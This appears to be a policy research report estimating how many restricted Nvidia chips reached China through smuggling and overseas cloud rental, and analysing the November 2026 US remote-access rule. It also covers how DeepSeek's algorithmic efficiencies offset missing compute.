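Much of the gap between these estimates and Epoch AI's comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips, 30 percent more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. In H100-equivalents, the gap grows to 54 percent because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer old A100s than Grunewald and Fist do.

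The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its resale simulation on the CNAS method. A single discovery can also change any of them a lot. When prosecutors charged the Supermicro employees, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### What customs records can show

Trade statistics can reveal shipments that journalists haven't investigated. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

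But customs records can differ without any smuggling. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server next. If a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese server and sends it on to China, only China's records count it as trade between Taiwan and China. Servers that Malaysian factories assemble and send through Hong Kong or Singapore could explain some of the Malaysian gap in the same way. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

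Prices help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more that year. These figures are good evidence that AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia in large numbers, but they don't identify the chips inside, and licensed H200 servers, which began to arrive in August 2026, also cost several hundred thousand dollars. The records may also miss a lot of smuggling, because shipments under a false description don't appear in the server statistics.

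Their larger claim, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, also draws on private data. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. The figure would be higher in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. This total is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, but it also covers most of 2026, and outsiders cannot check the private data.

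Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that systems weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, as Quartz reported that July. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had already told lawmakers of the smuggling, "It's a fact." In November 2026, a few days before Huang conceded to senators that smuggling was happening, the server maker Gigabyte said that one of its systems found in Shanghai, a rack with 72 banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026).

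### The smuggler's premium

Epoch AI lists two deals with both a normal price and a resale price. One broker sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, and another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million. The premiums were 106 and 28 percent, but in both cases the Chinese buyer paid about $50,000 per chip, as did a Chinese appliance maker that ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Chinese buyers thus seem to have faced roughly the same market price, and the premiums differ because the estimated normal prices do. A complete server costs more than the chips in it, so the smaller premium may be more accurate. That would fit Grunewald and Fist's finding that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

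Prices rose steeply in 2026.

| Date | Goods | Price in China | Multiple of the normal or US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 4,800 chips | $230 million | 1.3 |
| 2024–25 | About 2,000 chips | $103 million | 2.1 |
| June 2026 | Blackwell chips | Not given | About 2 |
| Late November 2026 | One B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 |

The June figure comes from *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026), and the November figure comes from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). In June, James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled, to as much as $82,000. For a standard server with eight chips, that is about $34,000 per H100-equivalent, as much as a new H100 would cost abroad. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces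 Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that a lender in Shanghai accepted the smuggled rack with 72 chips as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $2.9 million.

The US government's November rule took effect on November 19, a week before Ferreira's article, but it probably didn't cause most of the increase. Sellers were already asking three times the previous year's price for H200 servers by the end of October. The $3.4 million figure is also the highest asking price, and nobody has published a comparable B300 price from early November.

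The rule lowered prices outside China while raising them inside. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Rental prices in Asia dipped. The wider price gap makes smuggling more profitable. A B300 server that costs around $600,000 in the United States could bring in up to $2.8 million more in China.

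### Did higher prices bring in more chips?

Until the end of 2025, Chinese buyers seemed able to get restricted chips by paying smugglers extra. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and that their total compute tripled. Known prices stayed at or below about double the normal price. Dealers also responded quickly to new demand. After Washington halted exports of the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China within three months, according to the Financial Times. However, part of the estimated growth comes from Epoch AI's assumption that sales per dealer may have been larger during the H20 ban, and it was unsure whether the number of dealers had risen or fallen.

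Prices are available for 2026, but there is no published estimate of the number of chips smuggled. Higher prices could mean more smuggling, if buyers want more chips, or less, if smugglers have trouble getting them. The $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues found in 2026 trade data is more than three times the gap that Juniewicz found for the previous two years combined, which suggests growth. But the two figures cover different trade routes, and customs values may include the smugglers' markup, in which case the same sum pays for fewer chips than before.

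Still, the November premium is hard to explain if supply can expand easily. A dealer who could get another B300 server for $600,000 could undercut a rival asking $3.4 million and still make a large profit. Competition should have brought the price down, unless the expensive offers found no buyers. Some chips also leave China again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia.

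### How much enforcement changes supply

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. They allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. If all the chips reached China, this one scheme supplied about 141,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Shutting down such a scheme could noticeably reduce supply, though it wouldn't recover chips that have already arrived. Large schemes are also easier to discover, so the undiscovered trade may consist of many small ones that are harder to stop.

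Megaspeed started in 2023, won Nvidia's approval as a partner within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that the company's ownership was opaque and possibly tied to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

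US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department delayed blacklisting the company for months. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell them American technology and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but didn't state that any had taken place. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

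Seizures have been small by comparison. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth about US$13 million in June 2026 (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that they had intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million. Together, the two shipments were worth about 0.2 percent of the $11 billion in suspicious trade that year.

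BIS has few staff to expand enforcement. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and a worldwide enforcement budget of $55 million in 2024. The two brokers' deals described above brought in $103 million more than the goods were worth, almost twice that budget. At the highest November price, the markup on 20 B300 servers would equal the budget. Grunewald and Fist recommend rewards for whistleblowers, a duty to notify BIS of exports and changes of ownership, and software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. These measures would mostly make smuggling easier to detect, and a seller who expects to be caught needs a much higher premium.

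The November rule works at an earlier stage by requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Fewer chips should then reach the places where smugglers have diverted them. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Such a halt could reduce smuggling far more than seizures do, but it would also cut off honest buyers there.

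The June price jump suggests that enforcement can affect supply, but it followed both a crackdown on smugglers and a freeze at Chinese customs, so it is hard to tell how much the crackdown contributed. As with the H200, the two governments were restricting the same chips at the same time.

### Can smuggled chips form a large cluster?

The chips in Epoch AI's median estimate have a little more than half the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in total, but they are scattered. Dealers have described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and some of the biggest known buyers, such as the appliance maker, are not AI developers. In July 2025, Quartz reported Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in some three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, an average of about 3,200 each. If those were H100s, the example training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations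 would take about seven months at one such site.

Newer chips make smaller orders more useful. An order of 4,800 B200s would equal about 12,000 H100s and could finish the same run in a little over eight weeks. The servers that allegedly reached China through the Supermicro scheme in two months of 2025 would equal about 29,000 H100s. If one developer had bought them all, it could have finished the run in less than four weeks. But prosecutors describe a network of brokers, and nobody has published a list of the final customers.

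A developer could also assemble a cluster from many small purchases, but it would then have to make different chips and servers work in step, at the speed of the slowest. A complete rack like the one in Shanghai, by contrast, comes with the fast links that make 72 chips work as one machine. ChinaTalk doubts how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters because Nvidia wouldn't service them, though it leaves open how well other engineers could. The repair shops that GamersNexus visited can apparently fix at least individual boards.

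Evidence from the models themselves is less informative. Researchers have found signs that Chinese models ran on Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The developers could have used smuggled chips or rented legal ones in another country.

At the highest November price, $3 billion would buy about 880 B300 servers, or 25,000 H100-equivalents measured on 4-bit numbers. The same money would buy about 135,000 H100-equivalents in the United States. A well-funded Chinese developer could therefore still afford a cluster big enough for the example run, if dealers had that many servers to sell. The installations that outsiders have identified are much smaller. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that in October 2026 an Israeli security firm found 32 B300s on the network of state-owned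 China Telecom.

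## Can developers rent the computing power they may not buy?

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent restricted chips in Malaysia, Japan or even the United States and use them over the internet. US export controls limited where the chips could be sent, but not who could use them remotely.

Before the chip controls existed, BIS advised in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS could have made restrictions on remote use a condition of its chip licenses. The Biden administration chose not to, and the Trump administration had continued that approach as of May 2026, according to Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*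 (2026).

Renting was also much cheaper than the other ways around the controls. Smugglers charged a premium, and training on Huawei's chips costs several times as much as training on Nvidia's. A Chinese tenant in Malaysia used the same chips as any other tenant, and nobody has published evidence that it paid a higher rent, so its cost multiplier was probably close to 1.

Renting servers abroad caused some inconvenience. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese feature article, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for about 300 Nvidia servers that their employer had rented there. Developers later did more of this work remotely. The greater risk was that the US government could change the rules while many tenants were committed to contracts of five to seven years.

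### Who trained models on rented chips

TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They had steadily moved more of this work abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, enough to finish the example training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in less than three weeks.

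Smaller companies rented chips too. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train models for finance and science. If the chips were B200s, they could finish the example run in about four months, though INF Tech would still have had little compute for experiments. Cunningham estimates a run of that size for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tan thinks that such a cluster can adapt a frontier model but is orders of magnitude too small to train a new one, which seems too dismissive given that estimate.

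DeepSeek was an exception because it kept its training in China. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek got post-training of its V4-Pro model to work on about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Moonshot searched for chips worldwide.

Chinese companies could also have rented inside the United States, but much less is known about whether they did. Tan suspects that most preferred other countries because American agencies have more power to collect intelligence at home.

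### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute their Chinese customers use, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates an upper and a lower bound.

The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud companies have set aside for American frontier developers leaves 11 million, and King ends up with about 9 million available for rent. To use that much, Chinese companies would have had to rent every available chip in the world.

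King's lower bound is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, the total of the rentals that journalists and companies had reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. Analysts at ChinaTalk ran a simulation and got about 1 million.

| Estimate | Date | H100e rented by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | May 2026 | 670,000 |
| ChinaTalk | By May 2026 | About 1 million |
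| Institute for Progress | End of 2026, projected before the new rule | About 1 million |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027, projected before the new rule | 2.8 million |
| King, upper bound | May 2026 | 9 million |

King's upper bound is 13 times the lower one. At the lower bound, rental added more than 60 percent to the compute that China owned, but at the upper bound it would have made China's total about nine times what it owned. As far as King knows, cloud companies don't give the US government figures on these rentals either. So for years the government limited Chinese chip purchases without knowing how many of the same chips Chinese companies were renting.

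Kok and colleagues report the projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research. Wang thinks that data centers abroad supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. If that share amounts to 1 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies have another 2.3 million at home, but King's figures imply that China owned at most 1.1 million. The two estimates are half a year apart and may treat smuggled chips differently. Still, because they differ twofold on the chips in China, the share of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is uncertain.

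If Wang is right and Chinese companies lose all their rented compute, the 30 percent loss would set them back by about four months, assuming that frontier compute triples every year and that they copy nothing. The effect on training could be larger, because companies rented abroad partly to get large clusters of Nvidia's newest chips, which are hard to assemble in China.

Losing the growth in rented compute may matter more than losing the existing stock. The Institute for Progress projects that Chinese companies would have added 1.8 million H100-equivalents of rented compute in 2027. That is about twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

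### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The purpose was to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, sets out the main requirements:

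- **Remote access.** A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo.
- **Linked sites.** Data centers count together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.
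- **Changes of use.** A data center that bought its chips for other customers needs a license before it uses them to give Chinese companies more than the threshold.
- **Existing services.** Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".
- **Five more countries.** Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, but the exporter has to report the shipment.

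BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments on it until January 19, 2027.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach it, as do about 214 B300s, or 27 servers. Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) calls this amount negligible for developers that need clusters of 10,000 chips. On 760 H100s, the example training run would take about two and a half years.

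BIS still applies the license requirement to chips, depending on what the data center will do with them, and did not simply declare that renting out compute is an export. The 2009 opinion therefore survives in a much narrower form. For operators whose chips are already installed abroad and serving Chinese tenants, the stated penalty is trouble buying more. An operator that plans to expand has to take that seriously, but one content with its present chips may not have to. BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so courts may have to decide how far back the rule applies.

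### What developers can still rent

A Chinese company can still rent below the threshold. It would need at least 27 separate data centers to collect 20,000 H100s that way, and connecting them for one training run would probably make them count as linked. Small rentals are better suited to experiments and inference. What counts toward the threshold is also somewhat unclear. In Morrison Foerster's summary, it is the total compute that a data center provides to all its Chinese customers, while Wiley Rein's refers to compute provided to a single entity. On the first reading, a data center with ten Chinese tenants could give each of them only about 76 H100s.

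Data centers inside the United States are a much bigger gap. Under the export rules, selling chips to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. Nanos and colleagues pointed out on December 4 that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan had predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese customers toward American ones. American data centers have plenty of compute in principle, but Chinese companies would have to outbid American developers that are also short of it.

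The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. It would treat remote access to chips as an export, which would let BIS require licenses for rentals, including those in American data centers, and punish cloud companies that break the rules. The House passed one version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A revised version had passed the House by May 2026, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among forthcoming legislation. Even if the act became law, BIS would still have to write the restrictions.

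Tan gives several arguments against such controls. Washington can use the threat of a cutoff only once, so it may want to save it for when Chinese AI looks more dangerous. American intelligence agencies might learn about Chinese developers from their use of American machines. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. The intelligence argument supports keeping Chinese tenants in the United States and pushing them out of Malaysia, and the November rule encourages both, intentionally or not.

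Enforcement is difficult in either place. A developer can rent through shell companies, hide its location and spread its work over several clusters, so the cloud company has to find out who its customer really is. The November rule applies only to suppliers that have "knowledge" of the use, which gives them a reason not to find out. The rule also exempts commercial recommenders, presumably software that picks videos or products for users. If so, someone will have to check that a customer who rents a cluster for recommending videos isn't also using it to train a language model.

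The rule's effect would also depend on how readily BIS grants licenses. If BIS approved most applications, the rule would amount to a paperwork requirement. If it refused them, Chinese developers would have little left to rent beyond small amounts of computing power and capacity located in the United States.

### What companies did in the first weeks

The rule resembles a natural experiment, a sudden change that affects some companies and places but not others. Analysts could compare Chinese developers that rented abroad with DeepSeek, which trained at home, or compare rental prices for computing power in Beijing and Virginia. But the rule's effect is hard to isolate because other events happened at the same time, including the news of Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments and the blacklisting of Megaspeed. Chinese companies had also been scrambling for overseas capacity before the announcement,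 as Reuters reported on November 12.

Tencent gave the most detailed response. On a November 18 earnings call, its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that Lau said both rented and owned compute were constrained, and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer. Inference was less of a problem. Huxiu's *小微日活3000万* (2026) reports that James Mitchell, another Tencent executive, said the company could run it efficiently on a surprisingly small number of domestic chips. Lau doesn't seem to expect a permanent limit. In Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), he says the American embargo will slow AI down but China's own suppliers will catch up.

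Mitchell also said Tencent was leaving some compute contracts it had already paid for. A decision about money is more informative than a forecast. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centers.

Lenders and suppliers reacted faster than the rule required. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, and data centers with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Huxiu reported that Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease on B300 chips in Indonesia.

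These developments suggest that Chinese developers will rent less compute in the future, but nobody has yet measured a decline in the compute they use. Tencent's warning is only a forecast, and existing services can continue until February. A paused loan may resume, a seller may find a buyer who rents to the same tenant, and Moonshot may sign another lease in Texas.

### Rental prices

If the rule forces Chinese tenants out of foreign data centers, rents should rise in China and fall abroad. Stan's report that rents in Asia dipped after the announcement fits this, and at first sight, so do rents in China. *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, puts the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing at 65,000 yuan in June and 96,000 yuan in November. That is a 48 percent increase, from about $1.70 to $2.50 per chip per hour for a server with eight chips.

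But rents were rising almost everywhere. *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强* (Zhang, 2026) reports, from Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, that customers who renewed multi-year leases on H100-generation chips were paying up to twice as much as before, and that rents for B300s had risen more than 60 percent since the chip's launch. The research firm Silicon Data found that the price of renting a B200 without a long contract rose 28 percent from May to November, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

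Silicon Data also found that H100 rents rose by clearly less than B200 rents. If its data mostly describe the market outside China, H100 rents there rose by less than 28 percent, while rents around Beijing rose by 48 percent. Beijing would then have become at least 15 percent more expensive relative to the rest of the world. This is a rough comparison of two sources covering slightly different months. The November figure for Beijing also combines the weeks before and after the rule, and the crackdown on smuggling had been pushing Chinese prices up since June.

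Stock prices are also inconclusive. Eastmoney's *GPU租赁价走高！算力租赁概念密集涨停* (2026) reported that on November 18, shares in more than ten Chinese companies that rent out compute rose by the maximum the exchange allows in a day. Investors may have expected the rule to bring these companies more customers, but they may also have been reacting to Nvidia's announcement shortly before that rents were rising around the world.

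### Large companies and start-ups

Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, expects fierce competition for compute inside China. Ho told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in their own data centers and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable, since they may have to rent from these rivals. Even DeepSeek, which did not depend on foreign data centers, faces waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

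Higher rents inside China go to whoever already owns chips there, including Tencent. Its executives said in the summer that it could resell compute it had paid for a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30 percent, but that it would not. By November it was offering part of its new capacity to outside customers, and its revenue from renting out chips had grown more than 30 percent in a quarter. All of that growth came before the rule, under which Tencent may lose foreign compute for its own training but still earn more from start-ups that have lost theirs.

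Moonshot shows how a rule can limit a well-funded developer. After its latest funding round, it could easily afford a $150 million lease. At American prices, that sum would buy about 250 B300 servers containing a total of 2,000 chips, more than nine times the new threshold. The lease may have covered more or fewer chips, depending on its length. If Moonshot cannot replace the leased capacity at any price it can afford, the rule has capped its compute. Moonshot was already short of compute before the rule and had stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing K3.

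The effect on China's best models is uncertain. If the large companies absorb the remaining compute, fewer developers will compete at the frontier, but those that still do may each have as much as before. However, Moonshot is both one of the strongest Chinese developers and one of the most exposed, and the large companies did much of their own training abroad.

### What would show a cap

Over the next year, several kinds of data could show whether the rule limits Chinese developers or only makes their compute more expensive.

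| Evidence | If compute has become more expensive | If the rule imposes a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rents in China, compared with rents abroad for the same chip | Higher at first, then closer together as new supply arrives | Still far apart, with little new supply |
| Compute rented outside China | Recovers, perhaps in the United States or under license | Falls after February 17 and stays low |
| Spending by Tencent and Alibaba | Moves to other sources of compute | Falls below plan although demand is strong |
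| New models | A few months late, then at the old pace | Further behind schedule with each generation |

Spending is probably the easiest to track. Tencent plans to keep its investment at peak levels through 2027 and expects to recover some of its advance payments, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). The main question is whether it can find other chips to buy with that money.

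Tencent's release schedule is another test. The company previewed the third version of Hunyuan in late April 2026 and the fourth on August 28, so at that pace it would preview the fifth around the end of December. A delay until spring would be consistent with its warning, but it would take at least one more generation to tell whether the setback was isolated or growing.

In Silicon Data's figures, rents without a long contract rose twice as much as rents under two-year contracts, which suggests that customers expected the general shortage to ease. If two-year rents in China rise as fast as short-term ones, that would show that customers there expect their own shortage to last.

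The license applications may also give BIS its first good count of Chinese rentals. Data centers above the threshold must apply by February or cut back their services, and BIS could learn how much compute was involved either way. The total alone, if published, would be enough to show whether King's lower bound was close.

China's import policy complicates all of these tests. If about 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, letting them in would replace more than half of the estimated 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the government keeps them out while Chinese developers run short of computing power, its import policy will be responsible for part of any cap.

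## Can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

A developer that cannot get more chips can look for better methods, which reduce the number of operations it takes to train or run a model of a given quality. US export rules do not cover published research. DeepSeek is the best-known example of this approach, and it has published enough detail for outsiders to check its arithmetic. Its methods save a great deal of compute, but developers with far more chips can use most of them too, which limits how much the methods help a restricted developer catch up.

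### Ways to save compute

The largest apparent saving comes from using only part of the model for each token. A dense model runs every token through all its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its parameters in many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the operations of a dense model of the same size. This comparison overstates the saving, because the dense model would perform better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies to estimate that the saving is about twofold for models of equal performance. The method also saves no memory for parameters, since the chips still have to hold all the experts.

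Using shorter numbers saves arithmetic and memory. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, keeping the more sensitive steps at higher precision. Its V4 models store the experts' parameters in 4 bits. Each halving can be done only once, and few bits are left to remove. The gain in speed also depends on the hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that existing chips process V4's mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit numbers alone.

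Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, takes a lot of computation and memory when the input is long. The chip has to keep data on all the earlier tokens in fast memory, which Chinese chipmakers are shortest of. DeepSeek compresses these data, and its models use only the most relevant parts. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the stored data that its predecessor V3.2 needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's September model stores 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what its first model stored. A million tokens then take up 0.9 gigabytes instead of 389, which would have filled the memory of about five H100s.

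Better training data lets a model learn more from each token. DeepSeek filters out automatically generated web pages and favors mathematics, code and scientific papers. The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper introducing the DCLM dataset claims a tenfold gain, but according to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets in its comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

Engineers can also adapt their software to weak hardware. The H800 has slower links than the H100, and a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips because a token's experts may sit on different ones. To train V3 on H800s, DeepSeek wrote its own communication code and ran the transfers while the processors were computing. By the standard rule of thumb, the main training run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It used 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about a third of its peak speed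 on 16-bit numbers. A well-run H100 cluster reaches 40 percent, which is not much higher, although V3's figure was helped by its use of faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Developers cannot estimate the total savings by multiplying the savings from each improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements in small models, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

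### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's famous figure for V3 is the number of chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

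DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $61 million at the illustrative price of $30,000 each. The post-training cost is so small partly because V3 learned from the outputs of a reasoning model in DeepSeek's R1 series, which the company had trained separately.

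V3's final training run still used little compute for its time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality that took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, also 11 times as many as V3. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the number of parameters used per token explains nearly all of the difference in GPU hours. Meta could also have chosen a mixture-of-experts design, which V3 uses.

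Ordinary scaling formulas give a figure close to the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, which some people suspected were understated. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. V3 was an efficient model that followed the usual relation between size, data and compute.

### DeepSeek's models of 2026

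The same rule of thumb gives rough figures for the pre-training of DeepSeek's later models. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, and the estimate uses the 16 billion figure for every token.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
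| V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek has made large efficiency gains in a short time. In its own tests, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks before post-training, with about three-quarters of the compute V3 needed. V4.1-Flash then roughly matched V4-Pro with less than half the compute.

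DeepSeek used more compute overall even as its algorithms improved. V4-Pro took about three times as many operations to train as V3, which came out 16 months earlier, and that excludes post-training. This is an increase of about 2.3-fold a year, compared with four- to fivefold for the world's largest training runs. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash's post-training involved no new algorithms, and that the improvement came from more and better data, more practice tasks and more attempts at them. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from extra compute.

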